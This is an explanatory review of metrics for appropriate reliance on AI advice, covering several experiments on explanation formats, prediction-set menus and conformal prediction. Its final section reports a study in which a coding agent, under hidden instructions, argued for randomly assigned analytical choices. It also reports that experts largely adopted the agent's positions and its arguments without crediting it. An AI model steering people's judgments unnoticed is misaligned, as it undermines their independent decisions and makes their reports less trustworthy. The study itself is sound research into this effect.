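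The evidence that format affected reliance is stronger for right advice than for wrong advice. The share of right advice that people followed differed significantly between the four formats (p = 0.0008). The share of wrong advice they overrode did not differ significantly (p = 0.218), but each format had only 240 trials with wrong advice, compared with 720 with right advice. If those trials are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in overriding between the barest and fullest formats runs from zero to about 17 points, twice the observed fall. When the researchers pooled the groups with and without explanations, separate verdicts significantly reduced overriding, from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.040).

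The accuracy results are not clear-cut either. Explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 points, which was significant in the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025). Separate verdicts raised it by 2.2 points, which was not significant (p = 0.074). The difference between the barest and fullest formats was significant (p = 0.009, also one-sided). The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3.7 points for explanations or separate verdicts, and 5.9 points for a comparison of two single formats. All three observed effects were smaller than these thresholds, so the result for separate verdicts doesn't show that they have no effect on accuracy.

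Explanations look more selective than separate verdicts. They significantly increased how often people followed right advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%, and reduced how often people overrode wrong advice by 2.3 points, which was not significant. The researchers also tested directly whether explanations affected right and wrong advice differently and found no significant difference (p = 0.40), so the results don't show that explanations help people accept right advice in particular.

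Showing people separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications affected their reliance when the verdicts agreed, but changed almost nothing when they conflicted. When the verdicts agreed, showing them made people follow right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) and override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). People treated agreement as a sign that the recommendation was right, even though the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed.

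On listings where the verdicts agreed, accuracy rose by 3.8 points, because a gain of 9.2 points on the three quarters where the AI was right outweighed a loss of 12.5 points on the rest. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same behaviour would have lowered accuracy by about 1.7 points. The display would become harmful if AI accuracy fell below about 58%. This estimate is rough because the verdicts agreed and the AI was wrong on only eight listings.

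### Four ways to explain a bird identification

In the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues, almost every measure has a different winning format. Participants saw the AI's answer alone, with highlighting on the photograph, with two similar photographs from the AI's training data, or with those two photographs and highlighting on them.

| What people saw | RAIR | RSR | First accuracy | Final accuracy | Change |
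|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 41.1% | 88.8% | 59.7% | 66.9% | +7.2 |
| With highlighting | 33.1% | 83.7% | 61.4% | 65.5% | +4.1 |
| With example photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 58.1% | 65.4% | +7.3 |
| With highlighted examples | 50.4% | 72.7% | 57.8% | 63.4% | +5.5 |

Highlighted examples have the highest RAIR and the lowest RSR. The AI's answer alone has the highest RSR and final accuracy, while plain examples do best on the change in accuracy, by a tenth of a point. Final accuracy is a slightly unfair comparison because the groups' scores differed before they saw any advice, with the highlighted-examples group starting about two points behind the group that saw only the AI's answer.

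RAIR and RSR both differed significantly between the four formats (p = 0.007 and p = 0.008). RAIR was higher for the two formats with examples than for highlighting alone (99% confidence interval 0.3 to 32.9 points). RSR was lower for the formats with examples than for the two without (95% interval 0.8 to 19.8 points). The differences in accuracy are much less certain. The largest gap in the last column is between examples and highlighting, and its interval runs from roughly −1 to 7 points if the groups were about equal in size.

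These large differences in RAIR and RSR had little effect on accuracy because they mostly cancelled out. The AI was right on 7 of the 12 photographs. If people were about 60% accurate on every photograph, they would have started with 2.8 mistakes that the AI's correct advice could fix and 3 right answers that its wrong advice contradicted. With highlighted examples, they would correct 1.4 mistakes and give up 0.8 right answers. With the AI's answer alone, they would correct 1.2 and give up 0.3. The net gains are 0.6 and 0.8 right answers out of 12, respectively.

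These two formats would give equally many right answers if the AI were right in 63% of the disagreements, but it was right in roughly half. With the same people, highlighted examples would therefore give more right answers than no explanation if the AI were more than about 72% accurate. Casolin and colleagues deliberately set the AI's accuracy close to that of people in a pilot study, so the ranking of formats by accuracy might not hold for a bird-identification app that is right 90% of the time.

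Complementary performance doesn't help choose between the formats, because all four groups scored significantly higher than both their own first answers and the AI's 58%. When the researchers split participants by their first scores, this result largely disappeared. People who started below the AI's accuracy improved but did not significantly beat the AI. People who started at or above it did beat the AI, but this was easy because they had been selected for their high first scores. They improved on their own first answers only when they saw no explanation, and the evidence for that improvement was weak.

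A second part of the experiment supports yet another conclusion. Participants looked at four new photographs with an explanation but no answer, and guessed which species the AI had chosen. This tested how well explanations help people predict the AI. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was of high quality, people who saw examples guessed its answer 33.6 percentage points more often than people who saw only highlighting. A researcher who judged explanations by how predictable they make the AI would therefore choose examples. Yet in the main experiment, the groups that saw examples abandoned more right answers to follow wrong advice. Casolin and colleagues suggest that a good set of examples can make a wrong answer look convincing.

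*More Isn't Always Better* also found different results for RAIR and accuracy. Participants had a higher RAIR when three AI advisers agreed than when they were split, but their accuracy on initial disagreement did not differ significantly.

### Three ways to make people more careful

Bo and colleagues compared formats designed to stop people from relying too much on a language model. Half of the experiment was the jar estimates described earlier. In the other half, the same participants answered two difficult LSAT questions, each with five options, before and after seeing advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The control group saw a recommended answer with an explanation. Another group saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw words to which the model had given a low probability highlighted in red and pink and described on screen as uncertain. The last group saw an argument for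 an answer without the answer itself, so they had to work out which option it supported.

To summarise the results in one number, the researchers divided the rate at which people accepted good advice by the rate at which they accepted bad advice:

Appropriate reliance ratio = RAIR ÷ (1 − RSR)

A ratio of 1 means that people accepted good and bad advice equally often, and a higher ratio is better. In the opening example, the ratio is 1.2 for format A and 2.7 for format B. The table shows the results for the LSAT questions.

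| What people saw | RAIR | RSR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The reminder wins on RAIR and on the ratio, while leaving out the answer wins on RSR. Compared with plain advice, highlighting and leaving out the answer both raised RSR significantly, but only the reminder raised the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). That was the only significant result among the experiment's twelve comparisons of ratios, and it rests on two LSAT questions, so a peculiarity of either question could have produced it.

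The ratio is also biased, because it rises when people become more reluctant to accept any advice. In the earlier example, where d′ stays at 1, a person who leans neither way accepts 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice, which gives a ratio of 2.2. If they are very reluctant and accept only 16% and 2%, the ratio rises to 7.0. If they are very willing and accept 93% and 69%, it falls to 1.3. A format can therefore raise the ratio by making people less willing to accept advice, without improving their judgement. RAIR has the opposite bias and rewards formats that make people accept everything.

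The highlighting may be a case of this. It had a higher ratio than plain advice, but it lowered RAIR by 14 points and raised RSR by 18. People's first answers to the LSAT questions were right only 36% of the time, so they had many more mistakes to correct than right answers to protect. If half the advice was right, and people defended right and wrong first answers equally often, these changes would have lowered accuracy by about 1 point. By the same rough calculation, the reminder would have raised accuracy by about 4 points, and leaving out the answer would have raised it by about 1.

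The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between plain advice and any of the other formats. That doesn't rule out a difference, because with about 200 answers per format, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting one only if it was about 14 points or more. RSR could also improve without a gain in accuracy, because Bo and colleagues' version includes cases where the person and the AI make different mistakes, and keeping a wrong answer doesn't improve accuracy. If wrong first answers were spread evenly over the four wrong options, more than half of the cases included in RSR would be of this kind.

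For the jar estimates, the winning format also depends on how far people have to move their estimate toward the advice before it counts as reliance. Bo and colleagues used three cut-offs for the weight of advice, and counted advice as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's first estimate.

| Weight of advice that counts as reliance | Highest RAIR | Highest RSR | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
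| Above 0.01 | Highlighting (93%) | Answer left out (43%) | Highlighting (1.20) |
| Above 0.5 | Plain advice and highlighting (80%) | Answer left out (55%) | Reminder (1.38) |
| Above 0.99 | Plain advice (47%) | Reminder (79%) | Reminder (1.91) |

No format's ratio differed significantly from that of plain advice at any cut-off, so the last column may reflect chance. But changing the cut-off alone changes the ratio. For plain advice, the ratio is 1.07, 1.32 and 1.45 at the three cut-offs, with the same participants and estimates each time.

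Some of the changes in RAIR and RSR were large. At the lowest cut-off, leaving out the answer lowered RAIR from 91% to 67% and raised RSR from 15% to 43%, and both changes were significant. At the middle cut-off, it lowered RAIR from 80% to 45%, with a reported p-value of 0.17. That p-value is probably a misprint, because a fall that large should be highly significant with roughly 90 relevant estimates in each group. People may not have thought the missing calculation was worth the effort. Relative to the time they took over their first estimate, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice without the answer as the control group spent on its advice.

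The control group, which saw plain advice, gave the highest average ratings for how accurate and helpful the advice was and how much confidence it gave them. People who saw the highlighting gave significantly lower ratings on all three. A company that chose a format from a satisfaction survey would therefore reject the reminder, which had the best ratio on the LSAT questions.

### When the measures agree

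If one format has both a higher RAIR and a higher RSR than another, there is no tipping point. On yes-or-no questions, that format produces more correct answers at any level of AI accuracy, as long as people keep their answers when the AI agrees with them. It also has a higher d′ and a higher ratio. The reminder increased both RAIR and RSR on the LSAT questions, although neither increase was significant by itself.

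*Adjust for Trust* reports a more consistent improvement. Laypeople answered 30 science questions, and doctors diagnosed 30 patients from their symptoms. After every problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. One version of the AI added an explanation supporting its advice, but only when the person's trust was below 5. Another added reasons its advice might be wrong, but only when trust was above 8.

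The researchers measured under-reliance and over-reliance separately in cases where people disagreed with the AI, then added the two together. For questions with two options, the total equals 2 − RAIR − RSR, so it falls whenever the plain difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice rises. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and the total by 9% to 38%, and accuracy improved by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and the total by 19% to 36%, and accuracy improved by 8% to 20%. Unlike the formats in the used-car experiment, these explanations did more than move people towards or away from the AI.

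There are two reasons for caution. An explanation early in the session can change how much someone trusts the AI later, so low-trust participants in one group may differ from those in another despite random assignment. Supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait before people could answer, and the wait may have contributed to the effect. Showing supporting explanations on every problem, regardless of the person's trust, did not bring similar benefits and made the doctors less accurate.

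Differences between metrics also make it hard to combine studies. In their review, Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which the intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which the intervention worsened it and six with no explicit effect. They list both highlighting and examples as having no effect. But the studies they reviewed did not share a definition of appropriate reliance, so some of the variation in results may come from the measures rather than the formats. From the averages in the bird experiment, a reviewer would classify examples as helpful by RAIR, harmful by RSR and ineffective by the change in accuracy.

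## How is reliance measured when the AI offers several options?

Some AI systems offer several possible answers instead of one recommendation. A diagnostic system, for example, may list three diseases that fit a patient's symptoms and leave the choice to the doctor. "Agreeing with the AI" could then mean choosing the top item or choosing any item. The advice can also be right, in the sense that the list contains the correct answer, while the person picks a wrong item.

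### What counts as agreeing with a menu?

Suppose every question has five possible answers. A person who ignores the AI is right 60% of the time and gives each of the four wrong answers 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. The AI's single recommendation is right 70% of the time, and its list of three answers includes the right one 90% of the time.

The person's answer matches a recommendation 60% of the time when the recommendation is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. A menu with the right answer and two wrong ones therefore includes the person's answer 80% of the time (60% + 10% + 10%), and a menu with three wrong answers includes it 30% of the time.

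Agreement with the recommendation = 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

Agreement with the menu = 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

All of this agreement is coincidental, but a researcher who compared the two figures might conclude that people rely more on menus. Counting only the top item as agreement doesn't help much, because someone who takes the second item has used the menu but would count as rejecting it. *More Isn't Always Better* had a similar problem because it used several AI advisers that could disagree. It defined reliance as following the majority, so a participant persuaded by the minority adviser would count as not relying on AI.

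First answers help, but the switch fraction still misses a lot. In 100 cases, the person's first answers would look like this:

| Does the menu contain the right answer? | First answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | 54 |
| Yes | Wrong, but on the menu | 18 |
| Yes | Wrong and not on the menu | 18 |
| No | Right | 6 |
| No | Wrong, but on the menu | 3 |
| No | Wrong and not on the menu | 1 |

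The switch fraction would cover only the 25 cases in which the first answer isn't on the menu. It would miss the 18 cases in the second row, where the person could correct a mistake by moving from one item to another. It would also miss any harm in the first row, where the person might abandon a right answer for a wrong one on the same menu.

### Measures that suit menus

Researchers can separate the decision to use the menu from the choice of an item:

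Good menus used = final answers chosen from menus that contain the right answer ÷ all menus that contain it

Bad menus left = final answers chosen from outside menus that lack the right answer ÷ all menus that lack it

Accuracy within the menu = right answers chosen from menus ÷ all answers chosen from menus that contain the right answer

The person who ignores the AI would have these scores:

| Measure | Single recommendation | Three-item menu |
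|---|---|---|
| Good menus used | 60% | 80% |
| Bad menus left | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy within the menu | 100% | 75% |
| Accuracy overall | 60% | 60% |

Only the last row is the same for both formats. The other rows depend on menu size, so they need a correction before anyone compares menus of different lengths.

One correction uses as its baseline a person who picks at random from all five answers. This person would agree with the recommendation 20% of the time and with the menu 60%. If random agreement counts as 0 and full agreement as 1, the person who ignores the AI scores (45 − 20) ÷ 80 = 0.31 with the recommendation and (75 − 60) ÷ 40 = 0.38 with the menu. The scores are now close, but neither is zero, because someone who is often right will often choose an answer on a good menu.

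Berger and colleagues' acceptance formula works better here because it uses a comparison group without advice to account for this skill. Suppose 78% of people who see the recommendation choose it, compared with 45% of people without advice, and 90% of people who see the menu choose one of its options, compared with 75% without advice. The raw increases are 33 and 15 points, but both are 60% of the possible increase (33 ÷ 55 and 15 ÷ 25).

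Accuracy within the menu needs its own baseline. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme users. One always finds the right answer if the menu contains it, and the other picks an item at random. In the example, the first would get 90% of all cases right and the second 30%. If menus vary in length, researchers should calculate the random user's expected score for each menu and then average those scores. Suppose half of the menus have one item, half have nine, and all contain the right answer. The random user is then right 56% of the time, whereas a calculation from the average length of five would give 20%.

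### Menus people can leave

Researchers often build menus with a method called conformal prediction and call the results prediction sets. They run a classifier on cases with known answers and record how plausible it rated each right answer. They then set a cut-off that the right answer would have passed in, say, 90% of those cases. For a new case, the menu includes every answer that passes the cut-off, so it is longer when the classifier is less confident. If the new cases resemble the old ones, about 90% of the menus contain the right answer, a share called the coverage.

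Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested such menus with 450 people in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw menus of exactly three items, and 50 saw conformal menus that included the right answer about as often as the three-item menus did. Participants could always choose an answer that wasn't on the menu.

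People were significantly more accurate with conformal menus than with three-item menus in all three tasks. In the emotion task, for example, their accuracy was 59.1% with conformal menus and 55.4% with three-item menus. The researchers also reported the adoption rate, the share of answers that people took from the menu.

| Task | Stated coverage | Average length of conformal menus | Adoption, three-item menus | Adoption, conformal menus |
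|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 1.68 | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 2.49 | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 98% | 1.82 | 99% | 99% |

Adoption of the conformal menus was close to their coverage, meaning that people's answers were on the menus about as often as the correct answers were. The researchers suggest that people may have seen more clearly when to trust a menu because the lengths varied. But the three-item menus were longer on average, so more answers would have been on them by coincidence. Matching percentages also don't show that people rejected the right menus. If 8% of menus lack the correct answer and people choose an answer outside the menu 8% of the time, they may be doing so when the menu contains the correct answer.

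A high adoption rate can also hide many mistakes. In the emotion task, about 41% of answers were wrong, but only about 8% of the menus lacked the right answer. So in roughly 33 of every 100 cases, people gave a wrong answer although the menu contained the right one. Only 8 of every 100 answers came from outside the menu, so at least 25 of these wrong answers must have been chosen from it.

People were most accurate when the AI offered only one option, partly because those cases were easier. People without help also did better on them. To find out whether a short list of options helps, researchers therefore have to compare people who saw the list with people who judged the same cases without it.

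A second experiment gives another reason not to judge menus by coverage or adoption. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had 600 people each do one of three tasks, such as identifying the occupations of people in photographs. They tested whether menus improved accuracy equally for photographs of different age groups, and for men and women in the other two tasks. Differences in benefit tracked differences in menu length, not differences in coverage or adoption. In the photograph task, one method equalised coverage across age groups by making menus longer for the groups that were harder to classify. Its menus raised the odds of a right answer by 37% for photographs of younger people and lowered them by 9% for photographs of older people, though the decrease was not significant.

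### A thousand possible labels

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared offering several options with offering a single recommendation. They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 categories. One group had no advice, and the others saw the classifier's top prediction, its top ten or a prediction set. Overall accuracy was 41% without advice, 63% with the top prediction, 64% with the top ten and 66% with a prediction set.

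These averages are similar, but the underlying results differ widely. Twelve of the 16 photographs had distortions, such as blur or snow, that the classifier had not been calibrated for. The table shows the results for distorted photographs that were hard for the classifier to label. The figures in brackets are the share of photographs for which the display included the right label.

| Length of the prediction sets | No advice | Top prediction | Top ten | Prediction set |
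|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter (30 labels on average) | 24% | 17% (0%) | 36% (60%) | 45% (90%) |
| Longer (91 labels on average) | 52% | 41% (10%) | 30% (20%) | 51% (90%) |

In the second row, people with the top ten were 22 points less accurate than people without advice, probably because they relied on lists that mostly lacked the right label. The prediction sets had 90% coverage in both rows, but they helped in the first and made no difference to accuracy in the second.

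For undistorted photographs, the researchers report that when people answered wrongly, the right label was on the display 60% of the time with prediction sets and 80% with the top ten. They take this as a sign that longer displays make the right label harder to pick out, but this percentage is a poor measure of how well people search a menu. The person who ignores the three-item menu in the earlier example gives 40 wrong answers in 100 cases, and the menu contains the right answer in 36 of them, or 90%. A display that always contained the right label would score 100% even if people made only one mistake. The better denominator is all menus that contained the right label.

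Zhang and colleagues also measured how far a wrong label was from the right one in a hierarchy of categories. For example, two breeds of dog are closer than a dog and a truck. For some hard undistorted photographs, seeing the top prediction hardly raised people's accuracy but brought their answers closer to the right label. Wrong advice can therefore give people useful information, but measures of agreement and accuracy don't capture this.

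Doctors can also give a diagnosis that is not on an AI's list of possible diagnoses. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians diagnosed written cases with such a list and others without it. The list contained the right diagnosis in half of the cases.

| | Physicians with the list | Physicians without it |
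|---|---|---|
| List contained the right diagnosis | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| List lacked the right diagnosis | 30.7% | 38.6% |

Physicians who saw the lists were 53 points more accurate when the right diagnosis was on the list than when it wasn't. Physicians without a list also had a 34-point gap between the same two sets of cases, so most of the 53 points came from differences in case difficulty. The list itself appeared to raise accuracy by 11 points when it contained the diagnosis and lower it by 8 when it didn't, but neither effect was significant.

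*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) examined how often diagnoses from an AI's list appeared among the physicians' own. The 22 physicians could give up to three diagnoses per case, so their answers could overlap with the AI's by coincidence more easily than if they had given only one.

### Menus people must choose from

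Some systems require people to choose from the options the AI offers. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports a study in which 2,751 people sorted noisy pictures into 16 categories, giving 194,407 answers. In the strict version, people had to choose one of the offered options. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and name a different category. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. The researchers tried many cut-offs for which options to offer, and people did better with the strict version at every cut-off that gave competitive results.

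To explain this, the researchers counted how often people in the lenient version found the right answer outside a menu that lacked it, and how often they answered wrongly when the menu contained the right answer. The second count was always larger, but it probably included some wrong answers chosen from the menu, a mistake people can also make in the strict version. A fairer count would include only the mistakes people made by leaving a menu that contained the right answer.

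In the earlier example, the person would choose an answer outside the menu in 18 cases where the menu contains the right answer, and would find the right answer in 6 cases where the menu lacks it. Restricting the person to the menu would lose those 6 right answers, so it would improve accuracy only if they picked the right item from more than 6 of the 18 menus, which means doing better than random choice among three items.

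Overall accuracy can rise even though some people would have done better alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, estimate how often strict menus cause such harm, and find a trade-off between harm and accuracy. The only data the estimate requires are people's unaided answers, but it also depends on an assumption that nobody can verify. The 2023 study made an assumption of this kind, that anyone who would pick the right answer from a longer menu would also pick it from a shorter one that still contained it. Under that assumption, menus cause harm only when they lack the right answer, as in the 6 cases above.

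Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, applied strict menus to a game in which 1,600 people fought a wildfire on a grid. At each step, players chose a burning tile to put out, and the system blocked the tiles that its AI rated too low. With the best menu width, players scored on average about 30% better than unaided players and 2.3% better than the AI.

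Complementary performance is easier to achieve with a menu of options than with ordinary advice. The narrowest menu leaves almost no choice, so the player carries out the AI's decision, and the widest lets the player choose freely. The best width should therefore do at least as well as either the player or the AI alone. Straitouri and colleagues tested 45 widths, and the highest of 45 averages will tend to slightly overstate how well that width performs. However, the advantage over the AI was also significant when they pooled the games from five neighbouring widths. Measures of reliance add no information, because all players follow the menu 100% of the time.

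### When the AI recommends nothing

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three roles for an AI. In a sequential design, 140 participants sorted 20 news items into business, entertainment or politics. The Recommender showed a category and highlighted the words for and against it. The Analyzer showed the words for and against every category and marked the two it rated most likely, without choosing between them. The Devil's Advocate showed only the words against the participant's first answer, even if the AI had predicted the same category, and marked another category to consider.

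People working alone were about 80% accurate. Some participants worked with an AI that was 90% accurate, and others with one that was 65% accurate. With the more accurate AI, the Recommender role led to significantly higher accuracy than the Analyzer or Devil's Advocate roles. With the less accurate AI, accuracy was highest with the Analyzer, but it was significantly higher only than with the Devil's Advocate.

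The researchers also reported over-reliance and under-reliance for all three roles:

Over-reliance = wrong final answers when the AI's prediction was wrong ÷ all wrong AI predictions

Under-reliance = wrong final answers when the AI's prediction was right ÷ all right AI predictions

With the worse AI, over-reliance was significantly lower for the Analyzer and the Devil's Advocate than for the Recommender. But people in the first two groups never saw the AI's prediction, so they could not follow it. For them, the two measures are just error rates on the items that the AI got wrong and right, respectively. Someone who got 80% of all items right without looking at the AI would have an over-reliance of 20%. Even a wrong answer that differed from the AI's would count as over-reliance.

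The over-reliance figures for the better AI also come from very few items, because an AI that is 90% accurate makes only two mistakes in 20. With that AI, over-reliance was significantly lower for the Devil's Advocate than for the Analyzer, but the difference could be due to something peculiar about the two news stories it got wrong.

When the AI recommends nothing, people can still over-rely on it if its evidence leads them away from a right answer. Researchers can measure how often people abandon a right first answer, and compare that rate with the rate among people who answer twice without AI. For the Devil's Advocate, this measure matters more than agreement with a hidden prediction. Participants' first answers were right about 80% of the time, so about four in five of its challenges were to right answers. An ideal participant would resist those challenges and reconsider only the other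 answers. The Analyzer marks two categories as options, so researchers can count how often people chose one of them when the right category was among the two.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses measures that do not require an AI recommendation. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a theme was present. One group had no AI, three saw a recommendation in different forms, and one explored the AI's evidence without a recommendation. The researchers used people's answers, not their responses to advice, to calculate d′, the ability to detect the theme, and c, the reluctance to say it is present. Both can be compared across all five groups, and c can show that evidence pushes people towards "yes" even if d′ stays the same.

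### Comparing a menu with a single recommendation

RAIR and RSR can rank the wrong format higher when the formats give different advice. In the example with five possible answers, suppose the same AI produces both the menu and the single recommendation, and people initially answer 60 of 100 cases correctly.

With the recommendation, people correct 14 of the 28 mistakes it could correct and give up 6 of the 18 right answers it contradicts. With the menu, they correct 16 of 36 mistakes and give up 3 of the 6 right answers that are not on the menu and 1 of the 54 that are.

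| Measure | Single recommendation | Three-item menu |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 14 ÷ 28 = 50% | 16 ÷ 36 = 44% |
| RSR | 12 ÷ 18 = 67% | 3 ÷ 6 = 50% |
| All mistakes corrected | 14 ÷ 40 = 35% | 16 ÷ 40 = 40% |
| All right answers kept | 54 ÷ 60 = 90% | 56 ÷ 60 = 93% |
| Accuracy | 68% | 72% |

The recommendation scores higher on both RAIR and RSR, but people get more answers right with the menu. This couldn't happen with the two formats compared earlier because they gave the same advice on yes-or-no questions. Here, the menu gives people the chance to correct more mistakes and contradicts fewer of their right answers. Researchers can compare the formats fairly using the share of all mistakes that people correct and the share of all right answers that they keep, because both denominators depend only on people's first answers. They can also compare accuracy on the same cases, which doesn't require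 first answers if they assign people to formats at random.

To test for complementary performance, researchers should compare both groups' accuracy with that of the AI's top choice, which is right in 70 of the 100 cases. Only the group with the menu passes. The menu's 90% coverage is the wrong standard because people still have to choose an option from the menu. In the emotion task, people using conformal menus failed this test. They were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the classifier's top choice.

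It is harder to say how much people should rely on a set of options than on a single recommendation. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a prediction set is not fully defined. A 90% coverage rate is an average across sets, but someone weighing an option against their own opinion needs to know how likely that option is in this case. Adding a probability to each option would help, but comparing the set with a single recommendation is then fair only if the recommendation has a probability too. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the top prediction and the top ten came with confidence scores but the prediction sets did not, so the results don't separate the effect of offering a set from the effect of showing scores.

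Some displays show a single result along with alternatives. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people reviewed the work of an AI agent that analyses data. Such an agent makes many choices that the user hasn't specified, and its result can meet the stated requirements but still be wrong for a user with needs the agent had no information about. Participants rarely thought of alternatives by themselves, and they over-relied less when the screen showed some.

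## What can be measured when no answer is known to be right, or when people may decline to answer?

RAIR, RSR and every other measure that separates right from wrong advice require an answer key, and most experiments that use them also make people choose an answer. Much real advice comes without an answer key or a requirement to choose. An analyst choosing between two sound statistical methods has no right answer, and a doctor who is unsure can order another test instead of naming a disease. Researchers can still measure whether an AI changes the analyst's choice or stops the doctor from admitting doubt, but they need different experimental designs.

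### Choosing the AI's advice by coin flip

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. The participants worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to extend an advisory service to all farms or end it.

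Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions they had to make:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Statistical method | Compare levels of productivity, with adjustments | Compare changes in productivity over time |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
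| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The agent had instructions, unknown to participants, to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

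The coin flip solves the problem of coincidental agreement. Suppose 70% of analysts would choose yield per hectare without any advice. With a coin flip, the agent recommends yield per hectare to half of them and yield per operating cost to the other half. If they all ignore the agent, 70% of the first half and 30% of the second half match its advice, which averages 50%. This chance level stays at 50% whatever people prefer, so researchers need neither first answers nor a comparison group without AI. They can calculate the agent's influence directly:

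Effect of the agent's lean = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when it favours B

The percentages in this table are invented, but the middle row gives the same totals as the experiment.

| | Choose A when the agent favours A | Choose A when the agent favours B | Effect | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ignores the agent | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 50% |
| Many follow the agent | 94% | 22% | 72 points | 86% |
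| Everyone follows the agent | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 100% |

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, an effect of 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, the coin flip determined the choice in 72% of cases. In the other 28%, participants would have made the same choice whichever option the agent favoured, and the agent favoured their choice half of the time, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of agreement.

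A switch fraction would have missed most of this influence. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of the 200 analytical decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a side, so there was no first answer to change. In the remaining 46 or so, participants switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Comparing the two rates accounts for people who would have changed their minds anyway. But if the agent opposed half of those 46 views, the 60% is based on only about 23 decisions.

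The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not significant (p = 0.069). The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly, because the choice of method could move an estimate above or below the productivity rise of about 3% to 4% that the cooperative's board wanted to see. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the four analytical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. But the sample was small. With 50 people, a model that fitted each of the 16 combinations of leans separately would reach about 74% by chance.

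When participants justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A researcher who relied on these accounts would have underestimated the agent's influence. The accounts don't prove that participants were unaware of that influence, because people who justify a choice usually give their reasons without saying where they got them. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

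Earlier research without AI found a similar gap. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices they showed to estate agents and students. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it.

### Was the influence appropriate?

The coin flip cannot settle this, because the researchers chose analytical decisions on which either option was defensible, so following the agent could not be a mistake on any single one. An analyst with no preference could also save time by accepting the agent's suggestion. The agent seems to have improved the work as well. *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (IT之家, 2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. By these figures,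 relying on the agent was a good strategy overall, even though it meant that a coin flip decided most of the methodological choices.

People who gave up a view they had already formed are a greater concern. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Harm may also appear only when many analysts use the same agent. Suppose analysts working alone would split evenly between two methods. Anyone who read all their reports could see whether the conclusion depended on the method. If they all used an agent that favoured one method, an effect of 72 points would lead 86% of them to choose it, and readers would see a consensus that came from the agent. This could happen even if nobody instructed the agent to favour a method, since an agent without an assigned lean chose the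 same five options in 91% of test runs.

The effect may be a different size in ordinary use. The researchers told the agent to argue for one side and used a single task with synthetic data. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had at most two years of experience as analysts. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

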